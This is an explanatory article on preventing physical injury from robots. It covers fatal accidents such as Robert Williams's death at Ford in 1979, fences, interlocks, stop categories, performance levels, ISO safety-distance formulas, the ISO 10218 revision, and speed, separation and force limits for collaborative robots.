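# Limiting physical harm from robots by separation, human control, licensing and secure hardware

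## What it means to limit robot harm without relying on the robot's judgement

A robot can injure people by striking, crushing or trapping them, or by falling on them. Designers can try to prevent this by giving the robot rules of conduct, so that it recognises and avoids harmful actions. People can also use safeguards that work regardless of what the robot's software computes, such as a fence, a human operator, a requirement that the owner pay for injuries, or a motor circuit that an intruder cannot reach. These are non-autonomous controls because they do not rely on the robot's own judgement about harm, even if the robot itself moves automatically. Robot safety has mostly relied on such controls. *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) recounts that for decades companies dealt with the danger mainly by keeping people and robots physically apart.

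### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams is the first person known to have been killed by a robot. He was 25 and worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a five-storey machine built by a division of Litton Industries stored and retrieved castings. Its one-ton carts ran on rubber wheels and had mechanical arms that moved castings on and off the racks.

In January 1979 the machine was giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts it held, according to trial testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), and someone asked Williams to climb up and get parts himself. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), described him as investigating a malfunction. On the third level of the rack, a cart came up behind him, hit him and crushed him. The machine went on working. Co-workers found his body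 about half an hour later, according to newspaper reports cited in HowStuffWorks's *First killer robot was around back in 1979*.

The machine could not detect a man on the rack and change what the carts did. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues add that there was no fence to keep Williams out and no alarm to tell him a cart was coming. His family claimed in their lawsuit that the robot had no safety mechanisms at all, not even a warning noise, as the Computer History Museum notes in *What Happened on January 25th*. Litton, a defendant, alleged that Ford had not sent Williams to the training Litton provided, and had let him go in while the lockout system was off. (A lockout cuts a machine's power and keeps it off while somebody works inside.) The appeal courts did not rule on whether these allegations were true. The two accounts could be reconciled, since the rack may well have had a way of being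 made safe to enter that depended on somebody remembering to use it. An interlock, which stops a machine while a gate or guard is open, would have cut the power when someone opened the entry, without anyone having to remember.

In August 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded the family $10 million against Litton for negligence and breach of implied warranty. Justice Levin (1989), in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, recorded that the company settled for less, and the settlement contained no admission of negligence. Litton then tried and failed to recover the money from Ford. Throughout, the parties argued about design, warnings, training and lockout, which are all things that people do or neglect to do.

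### Two senses of autonomy

The Flat Rock carts were autonomous in one sense, because they moved without anyone commanding each movement. Autonomy can also mean that people trust a machine to decide what counts as harm. A welding arm in a cage has only the first kind, since it repeats its path all day with nobody at the controls but makes no judgements. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers by radio has neither kind. A driverless car has both, since its software must decide whether a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian and what to do about it.

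Many non-autonomous controls use sensors and act automatically, which can make them hard to tell apart from controls that rely on the robot's judgement. A workable test is whether an engineer can state the trigger in advance without mentioning people or harm, such as an open gate, a broken beam or a speed above the limit. A light beam across the entrance to a robot cell stops the arm whether a technician, a dog or a dropped glove breaks it. A safeguard that has to tell a person from something else relies on the robot's judgement. In 2009 Ana Maria Vital, who worked for a meat supplier in California, stepped into the cage of a box-stacking robot to free a stuck box. The robot gripped her as it would have gripped a box and crushed her torso. According to the business newsletter The Hustle, the robot supposedly had sensors to distinguish humans from boxes, and they failed.

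A robot can be unpredictable without having judgement. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in a project summarised by the University of Miami School of Law, found that American judges tend to picture a robot as able to do only exactly what it is directed to do. He thinks this is no longer true, if it ever was. A robot with a learned controller, a control program trained on data, can make movements that nobody specified, without understanding injury. That is a reason to want safeguards that work even when nobody can predict how the robot will move.

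### From command to contact

A robot injury usually happens in four steps. The robot receives a command, which may come from a stored program, a person with a joystick, a learned controller or an intruder on the network. Its electronics turn the command into current that drives a motor. The motor moves a mass, and the mass hits a body. The damage depends partly on the moving mass's kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A one-ton cart rolling at one metre per second carries about 450 joules, as much as a 46-kilogram weight has when it lands after a one-metre drop. At half the speed, the cart carries a quarter of that energy.

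A robot can keep harming someone after it stops moving. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes a 1984 death in which a robot pinned a die-cast operator against a safety pole. The robot stalled when it touched him but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next station heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. A safeguard that halts an arm but leaves the drive pushing may not free a pinned person.

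Separation acts at the end of this chain, by keeping people out of the robot's path or stopping the robot before they reach it. When separation uses an interlock, it also acts earlier in the chain, by cutting power to the motor. Human control acts mainly on the command. A person either directs every movement or watches a machine that moves by itself and intervenes when necessary. That person can also stop the motor with an emergency stop.

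Secure hardware is meant to ensure that commands come from someone entitled to give them, that sensor readings are genuine, and that no altered program can lift a speed limit. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, who work for a robot security firm and so have an interest in the point, usefully distinguish safety, which concerns the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, from security, which keeps the surroundings from interfering with the robot. In 2018 they reported that the internal networks joining a robot's sensors and motors often lacked even a simple authentication check. Anyone with physical access to such a robot could disrupt its behaviour, and presumably any safeguard that relied on the same network.

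Holding people accountable through licences, ownership registration and lawsuits affects whether they pay for safeguards such as fences before an accident, and who compensates the injured afterwards. It does not physically stop a moving robot arm. Calo traces the American cases back to the 1947 crash of an Army fighter on autopilot and finds that courts have mostly treated robots as mindless machines and held humans responsible, as Stanford CIS reported in *A Brief History of Robot Law*.

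### The hierarchy of controls

Specialists in occupational safety rank protections in a standard order. The best is to remove the hazard or substitute a lesser one. Engineering controls, which physically separate workers from the hazard, come next. Rules, including training, procedures, signs and permits, rank below them, and equipment that workers wear ranks last. At Flat Rock, removing the hazard would have required a machine that counted its parts correctly, so that nobody had to climb. An engineering control would have been a gate that cut power to the carts. The rules were the lockout procedure and the training course that, according to Litton, Ford neglected. A helmet would have been the last resort and would have given little protection against a one-ton cart.

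Rules come in this order because a rule has to work every time, through a person who may be tired or in a hurry. Suppose a careful worker enters a machine twice a day, 250 days a year, and forgets the lockout once in a thousand entries. The chance of at least one unprotected entry in a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. With ten such workers it is above 99 per cent. Most unprotected entries end without injury, which is partly why they become habitual. Training does not remove the problem. The die-cast operator who died in 1984 had recently attended the manufacturer's course, where he learned not to do what he was doing at the time of the accident. Interlocks fail too, but engineers can measure how often and add a second one.

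Fences and interlocks are engineering controls. A lighter or slower robot is a substitution, at least where a small motor, rather than software, sets the limit. Human control is harder to classify because it covers different arrangements. Moving the operator to a distant console removes the hazard for the operator, but not for a bystander. An enabling device, a hand-held switch that permits motion only while the operator keeps it in its middle position, is an engineering control. Telling someone to watch a screen and intervene if something looks wrong is often called human oversight, but it is a rule and has the weaknesses of rules.

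Operator licences rank equally low in the hierarchy of controls. Liability is not itself a control, but it gives manufacturers and employers a reason to adopt higher-ranked ones. Secure hardware doesn't prevent harm from a robot that works as its designers intended, but every engineering control that includes a computer depends on it. For example, a speed limit no longer protects people if an intruder switches it off over the network.

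### Rules for the robot, or for the people who deploy it

The best-known alternative is the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in his fiction in 1942. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Following these laws takes judgement. The robot has to recognise a person and foresee an injury, and it also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing. Asimov knew this was difficult, and in many of his stories the robots behave logically but still do the wrong thing.

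Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, replied to Asimov's laws in 2009 with three of their own. They objected partly on practical grounds, because robots could not infallibly recognise humans, perceive their intent or interpret a scene. This objection is weaker now that driverless cars carry passengers through city traffic using software that picks out pedestrians. The software is very often right, but it is still some way from infallible. Their larger complaint was that Asimov makes the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it, as the Williams family did.

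Murphy and Woods's first law applies to people. It forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They wanted recorders like an aircraft's black box, written safety plans, and a default action, such as returning home, for when the radio link drops. Their other two laws apply to the robot. It must respond to people in ways that suit their roles, and it must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. Murphy and Woods acknowledged the irony that their laws would need more capable robots.

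The strongest argument for keeping safety out of the robot's judgement is that people can check the result. An inspector can open the gate in a robot arm's fence a thousand times and see whether the arm stops. Nobody can test in the same way whether a household robot will judge harm correctly in every kitchen, because nobody can list all the situations it could face. A fence also works just as well if the software has a bug or the designers have misunderstood their own machine.

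People, however, are slow to react. Someone who is waiting for a signal needs about a fifth of a second to begin pressing a button, and someone who expects no trouble may need a second or more. A robot arm moving at two metres per second travels 40 centimetres in a fifth of a second, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in a second. The communication link adds a further delay for remote operators, and Murphy and Woods compared remotely operated robots to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. They accepted that where very short reaction times are needed, it may be right to prevent a pilot from overriding the software that keeps an aircraft within its limits.

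Automatic safeguards need not involve judgement. A light beam or a speed limiter acts faster than any person and follows a fixed rule. But fixed rules are not enough when stopping is itself dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls on whoever is below. A two-legged robot that loses power may topple, a driverless car may halt on a railway crossing, and a surgical robot may freeze with an instrument in the patient. In such cases the least harmful movement depends on the circumstances, and there may be no time for a human to choose it, so the machine has to. Lower speeds, lighter machines and emptier routes make such cases rarer but don't eliminate them. A factory arm on a fixed base mostly avoids this problem, because once its power is off and its brakes hold, it is about as dangerous as any other heavy object. A fence with an interlocked gate can therefore provide nearly all the protection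 needed.

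## Fences, interlocks and safety distances

A robot cell is a robot together with its tool, its workpiece and the equipment that protects people from it. Engineers begin designing a cell with the arm's reach, because that determines where the fence can go.

### The arm's reach and the fence around it

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for the US workplace safety agency's inspectors, defines the maximum space as everything that the arm, its tool and its workpiece could touch if every joint moved as far as its design allows. For an arm that reaches 2.5 metres in every direction, this space covers a circle of almost 20 square metres on the floor. A program that moves castings from a conveyor to a press might use only a quarter of the circle. Fencing off just that quarter would be dangerous, because a fault or a new program could send the arm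 anywhere in the circle.

To make the cell smaller, designers have to limit where the arm can go. They can bolt a steel block to the base to stop the arm from turning too far, or have a safety controller cut the power when a joint angle passes a set value. OSHA defines a limiting device as one that works independently of the robot's control program and application program, so an ordinary program that keeps the arm on one side does not count. The space the arm can still reach is the restricted space. It extends a little beyond the limit because a moving arm needs some distance to stop.

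The fence stands outside the restricted space and encloses the safeguarded space, which nobody should be able to enter without stopping the machine. The fence also needs some clearance from the robot. Slides from an OSHA presentation list a case in which a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. The manual chapter describes an accident much like the die-cast operator's death in 1984. Among the possible causes, it lists the position of the safety pole and a perimeter that let the worker in without triggering a stop.

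### Ways in

People have to enter a cell to clear jams and change tools, so the fence has a gate with an interlock. If the gate has no guard locking, anyone can open it while the arm is still moving, so it must be far enough away that nobody can reach the arm before it halts. A gate with guard locking stays bolted until the arm has stopped, so it can be closer, but people have to ask for entry and wait.

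Parts also have to get in and out, often many times an hour, and a gate would be too slow, so designers leave openings guarded by presence sensors. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts, and the robot stops when something blocks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a flat fan of light across the floor at about shin height, and the robot stops when something appears within a set area. Pressure-sensitive mats stop the robot when they detect weight.

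A pallet on a conveyor would break the sensor's beams just as a person would, so designers mute the sensor, which means switching it off for part of the robot's cycle. The opening is unprotected during muting, so the pallet needs to fill it closely enough that nobody can walk in beside the pallet.

A light curtain detects a person crossing it, but not a person already inside the cell. If the robot restarted as soon as the beams were clear, that person would still be inside. The robot must therefore stay stopped until someone checks that the cell is empty and then presses a reset button outside it. The button must be in a place with a good view of the interior and out of reach from inside. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, requires designers to work out how far a person inside could reach over, under, around or through the safeguard towards the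 button. A scanner that covers the whole floor of the cell is a useful addition to a curtain because it can detect a person who stays inside.

In one accident described in OSHA's chapter, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the cell was in automatic mode. The dirty reflector had apparently been keeping the robot stopped. Once it was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

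### From a broken beam to a motionless arm

When a hand blocks one beam of the light curtain, the receiver switches off two output signals, each on its own wire, within a few hundredths of a second. A safety controller, independent of the program that plans the robot's movements, reads both signals and switches off two outputs of its own. This opens two contactors, heavy relays wired in series in the motor supply. The motors lose power, and springs clamp the brakes on the joints.

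The brakes need current to stay released, and the contactors need current to stay closed. A cut wire, a loose plug or a power failure therefore stops the robot just as a blocked beam does. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, calls this the de-energisation principle. It works only if the machine is harmless without power. An arm holding an engine block overhead is still dangerous because gravity will pull it down. According to the guide, vertical axes need reinforcement such as supplementary mechanical brakes.

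Many modern drives have a function called safe torque off, which replaces the contactors. A drive turns a motor by switching its transistors in a precise pattern, and safe torque off blocks the switching signals. The motor then cannot produce torque, so the arm stops pushing. The drive is still connected to the mains, however, and an electrician who touches the terminals could get a shock.

Engineers distinguish three stop categories according to what happens to the power. In a Category 0 stop, the power goes off at once and the brakes alone stop the arm, so it may leave its programmed path. In a Category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control before the power goes off. In a Category 2 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest and hold it there with the power on, while a safety function monitors the arm and cuts the power if it moves. OSHA notes that a Category 2 stop lets work resume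 sooner and causes less wear on the contactors.

All of these can serve as protective stops, which a safeguard triggers automatically. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. It must be Category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older version of the manual chapter, defines it as a hardware circuit that overrides all other robot controls. The emergency stop is a back-up, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. Cutting the power may also fail to free a trapped person, since the brakes hold the arm in place. Rescuers need to know how to release the brakes or move the arm by hand.

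### How reliable a stop must be

A stop can fail because a contactor welds shut or wires touch, so the designer has to decide how often it may fail. The standard ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The designer chooses the level from how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. The level covers the whole function from sensor to motor, so an excellent light curtain cannot make up for a poor contactor. *Machine Safety*, a university text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the failure probabilities that define the levels, and the last two columns below convert them into more familiar terms.

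| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Failures per billion hours | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 to 10,000 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 to 3,000 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 114 years |
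| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 1,140 years |

After a dangerous failure, the stop would not work if someone needed it. A person can be hurt only if they enter the cell before anyone finds the fault. A company with a thousand cells at the bottom of level d should expect eight or nine dangerous failures a year.

Safety systems usually reach the higher levels by using two channels, each able to stop the robot by itself. This is why the light curtain has two output wires and the motor supply has two contactors. Without checks, one channel can fail unnoticed and leave only the other working for years, so the safety controller compares the two signals and checks that both contactors have opened. If the signals differ or a contactor has stayed closed, the controller keeps the robot from restarting.

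As a rough calculation, suppose a system has two channels and each fails dangerously 10,000 times per billion hours, so that one channel alone would reach only level a. If the channels fail independently and a daily check finds every failed channel, both will be down at the same time about 2.4 times per billion hours. But some causes disable both channels at once. If these account for just 2 per cent of failures, they add 200 per billion hours, and the system reaches only level d. Most of the remaining risk then comes from shared causes, so a third channel of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

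Hauke and colleagues give the example of an overvoltage in the power supply that disables two ordinary industrial controllers at once, even if they are different makes. They also warn that good failure figures are worthless if the designer has made a basic mistake, such as using a component in the wrong environment. A performance level estimates how often parts wear out or break, so it is of little use for judging whether the designer put the light curtain in the right place.

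### How far away the safeguard must stand

A light curtain lets a person through, so it protects them only if the arm stops before they can reach it. Until 2024, designers worked out the distance with this formula from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

S is the smallest permitted distance between the safeguard and the hazard, in millimetres. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching arm and 1,600 for someone walking. T is the time between the beam being broken and the machine stopping, in seconds. C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it blocks a beam.

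Take a light curtain that detects anything at least 30 millimetres thick, in front of a robot that stops in 0.4 seconds. The standard sets the allowance for such a curtain at 8 × (d − 14), where d is the detectable thickness. A curtain with d = 14 detects a finger and needs no allowance. With d = 30, a hand can slip some way through first, and C comes to 128 millimetres. Using the reaching speed of 2,000 gives a distance of 928 millimetres. Because this is more than 500, the standard allows the designer to use the walking speed instead, as long as the result does not fall below 500:

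S = 1600 × 0.4 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 640 + 128 = 768 mm

Stopping time accounts for most of the distance. Each extra tenth of a second adds 160 millimetres, so an arm that takes longer to stop or carries a heavier workpiece soon needs a bigger cell. The distance also depends on the sensor. A laser scanner's beam runs parallel to the floor, and a person can lean over it with an outstretched arm before their leg enters the beam. For a scanner mounted 300 millimetres above the floor, the 2010 edition sets C at 1200 − 0.4 × 300, or 1,080 millimetres. With the same robot, the edge of the scanner's field must be 1,720 millimetres from the hazard.

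The formula goes back to a European standard of 1998, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview published by a sensor manufacturer. The third edition of ISO 13855 came out on 21 November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from another supplier of safety equipment, gives the new version:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

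DDS replaces C, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. If a person could get past the safeguard in several ways, such as over or through it, the designer uses the largest allowance. Z is new and covers effects such as measurement errors, reflections that interfere with a sensor, and brakes that weaken with age. If the reaching allowance in the example stayed at 128 millimetres and these effects added another 50, the curtain would have to stand 818 millimetres away. Pilz adds that anyone who measures T should do so ten times and use the highest value.

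The 2024 edition also covers hazards that move towards a person after the safeguard has detected that person. Suppose a machine is moving towards someone at one metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. It travels 100 millimetres before braking and 150 while braking, so the designer has to add 250 millimetres to the distance. The new edition also includes rules for interlocked gates and for buttons and pedals that a person operates with one hand or foot.

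### ISO 10218 and who does what

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished cell. *Warning! Explicit Content* explains the revision. It is by Nelson Shea (2025), who chairs the expert group that wrote the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

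The manufacturer must build safety functions into the robot, such as a protective stop, a speed limit and joint limits, and explain how to use them. The integrator, the firm that turns the robot into a working cell, assesses the risks of each task, chooses the fence and sensors, and calculates the safety distances. OSHA insists on a separate assessment for each cell, even when two have identical equipment, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. The user, normally the employer, must keep the cell as the integrator left it, train the workers and repeat the tests.

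Many companies buy the parts and build the cell themselves. Nelson Shea points out that they may not realise Part 2 applies to them. Its requirements cover integration work, whoever does it. Users who hire an integrator should receive a handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use and the limits of its movement. Unless they know what the design assumed, they cannot easily tell whether it still covers a new task.

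The 2011 edition required a few safety functions, whereas the new Part 1 requires more than 20. Nelson Shea says that much of the revision spells out what careful readers could already infer. For example, the old edition had no explicit safety factor for lifting, although she knows of no case in which this caused trouble. The main benefit of stating one is that buyers can compare robots on the same basis. Other changes require new engineering or documentation. If a robot rides on a track, its speed limit must account for the movement of the whole base, and manufacturers must tell integrators how to achieve this.

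The new edition also divides robots into Class I and Class II and sets reliability requirements for the safety functions of each class, whereas the 2011 edition set performance level d as its general default. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards institute ANSI, adds that the new standard specifies a test for the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. This makes sense if Class I is for weaker robots, which can do less damage when a safety function fails. The revision took nearly eight years and also added requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

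A robot cell can meet Part 2 without a fence. Nelson Shea stresses that a robot cell is one that protects people from its risks, and that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may provide that protection.

### Standards and law

ISO 10218 is legally binding only when a contract or a law makes it so. OSHA's chapter suggests that employers require compliance in their contracts with integrators and then check for it. Most of the 160 members of the expert group come from industry, including robot manufacturers, integrators and users. The new edition cost US companies $244 when it came out, according to The Robot Report.

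In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 sets general requirements, for instance that a machine must not start unexpectedly. It leaves details, such as how far a light curtain must stand from a robot, to harmonised standards, which the European Commission lists. A machine that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may take another route if they show that it is good enough. Either way, they must assess the risks, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the machine. Lundteigen explains that a company that modifies a machine or joins several machines can become a machine builder itself and take on these duties.

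The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It applies directly in every member state, so states don't have to turn it into national law as they did with the directive. Lundteigen notes that the new rules cover autonomous machines, collaboration between people and machines, the safe use of AI, and cybersecurity. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 in spring 2027, so robot makers would face two deadlines within a few months.

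The United States has adopted the new edition as R15.06-2025, which is also voluntary. Mattalian (2026), in *Q&A*, lists it among the topics of an interview about robot safety standards. The law firm Orr & Reno points out in *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* that the OSHA chapter is not a rule either. OSHA has binding rules on guarding machines and on cutting off their power during maintenance. For other robot hazards, it can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. A published standard therefore matters indirectly, because an employer will struggle to argue that a hazard described in the industry's own standard was unrecognised.

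### Where fences and distances fall short

The distance formula covers people moving towards a machine, not objects flying out of it. ISO 13855 excludes ejected material, broken machine parts and parts that fall under gravity. OSHA lists failing grippers and bursting grinding wheels among the hazards of robots. A correctly placed light curtain offers no protection against a casting that a robot drops in mid-swing. Only a solid barrier strong enough to stop the casting can protect people, and to specify one the designer has to know the casting's weight and how fast it could be moving. Wire mesh may hold back a casting but let through fragments of a grinding wheel.

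The formula also depends on the stopping time, which can change after installation. Brakes wear, and a factory may fit a heavier gripper or speed up the program. If the stopping time in the earlier example grows from 0.4 to 0.55 seconds, the required distance rises from 768 to 1,008 millimetres. If the curtain stays where it was, a hand travelling at the assumed speed reaches the hazard 0.15 seconds before the arm stops. An inspector who breaks the beam will still see the arm stop, so someone has to measure the stopping time with an instrument to detect the problem. OSHA tells employers to recheck stopping performance and safety distances periodically, and to compare checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed those settings.

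The ISO 13855 formula also assumes that people don't run, jump or fall, and it covers only people aged 14 and over. A worker who runs through the curtain at three metres per second covers 768 millimetres in about a quarter of a second, well before the arm has stopped. These assumptions are reasonable in a factory where trained adults walk, but they would be a poor basis for protecting children from a robot in a shop or a home.

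The distances also take up floor space. Suppose the hazardous area is 3 metres by 3 metres, or 9 square metres. Light curtains 768 millimetres away on every side enclose nearly 21 square metres, and a scanner's field extending 1,720 millimetres encloses more than 41. Designers usually put a fence on most sides, because a fence needs no allowance for stopping time and can stand much closer, as long as nobody can reach over or through it. If the distances still do not fit, ISO requires the designer to choose another safeguard or change the machine, for example by making it stop faster.

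Lost production can cost more than the equipment. If workers enter a cell 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each entry stops the robot for two minutes, the factory loses 40 minutes, or about 8 per cent of the shift. This gives people a reason to defeat the interlock, and companies a reason to look for robots that can keep working near people.

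## Sharing space without a fence

Where people and robots work side by side, a limit on distance, speed or force replaces the fence. Engineers set the limit before the robot starts work, and a safety function enforces it whatever the robot's program commands. If a scanner detects an object closer than the permitted distance, the arm slows or stops. The scanner responds to any object, as a light beam does, so the response doesn't depend on the robot's judgement.

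*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways for people and robot arms to share space without a fence. In a monitored stop, the arm stands still with its power on while a person is in the shared area. In hand guiding, the arm moves only as a person leads it. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it always halts before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact, but restricts the robot's speed, mass and force to keep that contact below set limits.

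The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 named these methods without explaining how to carry them out. ISO added instructions in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which it later incorporated into Part 2 of the 2025 edition. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the texts and found that the distance formula is now binding. The force limits are in an annex that is only informative, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure contact forces.

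### Speed and separation monitoring

A light curtain stays in one place. In speed and separation monitoring, the protected distance surrounds the robot and changes with its speed. The formula resembles the one for light curtains, with the robot's own movement added. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, sets out the terms, which come to this:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

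S is the smallest permitted distance between the person and the robot. v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, which designers set at 1.6 metres per second unless a sensor measures it, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time before braking starts, and T_s is the braking time. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C is the allowance for reach, as for a light curtain, and Z is the allowance for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

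The table gives the distances in metres for a system that reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at a constant rate, with a combined allowance of 0.30 metres for C and Z.

| | Robot at 1.0 m/s, braking for 0.3 s | Robot at 1.0 m/s, braking for 0.6 s | Robot at 0.5 m/s, braking for 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
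| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Allowances | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **1.19** | **1.82** | **0.79** |

Doubling the braking time adds 63 centimetres to the separation distance. The robot's own travel accounts for 15 of them, and the other 48 are the distance the person walks while the arm is still moving. If the arm can reach one metre in every direction and the designer measures from the limit of its reach, the area in which a person triggers a stop grows from about 15 to 25 square metres. Removing the fence therefore doesn't necessarily save floor space, but people can walk through that space when they need to.

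The last column shows why it helps to slow the arm before stopping it. An arm at half speed stops in half the time with the same brakes, so a person one metre away would be too close to an arm at full speed but not to one at half speed. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in an outer zone, slows when they enter a middle zone and stops when they enter an inner one.

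A controller can also adjust the speed continuously by calculating the highest speed that the current distance permits, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains. In this example, that speed is about 0.78 metres per second when the person is a metre away. Within 0.46 metres, the arm has to stand still because even a very slow robot needs time to react.

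All this depends on realistic stopping figures. The sensor survey gives a separation distance of 0.236 metres, before sensor allowances, for a UR10e arm that moves at 5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds within 50 millimetres. Those figures are inconsistent, because an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 250 millimetres. Using that stopping distance raises the separation distance to about 0.44 metres.

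The method also fails if the sensor cannot detect the person, for instance because boxes block its view. If software has to pick out people in a camera image, the method still relies on the robot's judgement.

Suppliers are trying to shorten the distances by putting sensors on the arm itself. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced what it calls the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm certified to ISO 10218. The arm reaches 900 millimetres, moves at up to 10 metres per second, and adjusts its speed when its sensors detect an object within range. At top speed it would cross its reach in 0.09 seconds, so it presumably has to slow down a lot before anyone gets close. The certificate covers only the robot as sold, so whoever installs the arm still has to assess the finished cell.

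### Power and force limiting

Separation monitoring is of little use when a person and a robot have to hold the same part. The alternative is to let them touch but keep the contact mild. How mild it must be depends on whether the person can move away. Engineers call it transient contact when a robot briefly knocks a hand aside, and quasi-static contact when it clamps the hand against a table.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits mainly to a University of Mainz study, and also to earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers. The Mainz researchers applied slow, steady pressure to 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second. For a hand,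 the limit is 280 newtons in a brief impact, roughly the weight of a 29-kilogram object, and 140 newtons if the pressure continues.

A designer cannot apply a force limit directly to a robot that has not yet touched anyone, so the specification converts it into a speed limit. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the person's flesh, and its stiffness k says how much force it takes to compress it by a given distance. When the robot hits, the flesh compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the flesh has stored all the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

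½ × μ × v² = F² / 2k

Here v is the robot's speed relative to the body part and F is the force. μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's mass m_r and the body part's mass m_h:

μ = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h)

Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

Take a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms. The specification counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so this could be an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the specification's values for a hand as a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition kept the limits from 2016. The reduced mass is 0.571 kilograms, so:

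v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s

At that speed the hand absorbs about half a joule. The robot's mass makes little difference because the hand is light and gets knocked out of the way. A robot twice as heavy could still move at 1.34 metres per second.

A hand flat against a table cannot move out of the way, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's 12 kilograms. The permitted speed then drops to 0.30 metres per second and depends heavily on the robot's mass. The arm must also stop pushing or back away within half a second, because the force limit after that is 140 newtons. Using the higher speed for an arm that works just above a table is therefore a serious mistake.

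ISO/TS 15066 made this mistake easier to make. Kirschner and colleagues point out that it defined the two kinds of contact partly by whether the body part could move away and partly by how long the contact lasted. Many robots back off as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. That contact is clamping by the first criterion but a brief impact by the second.

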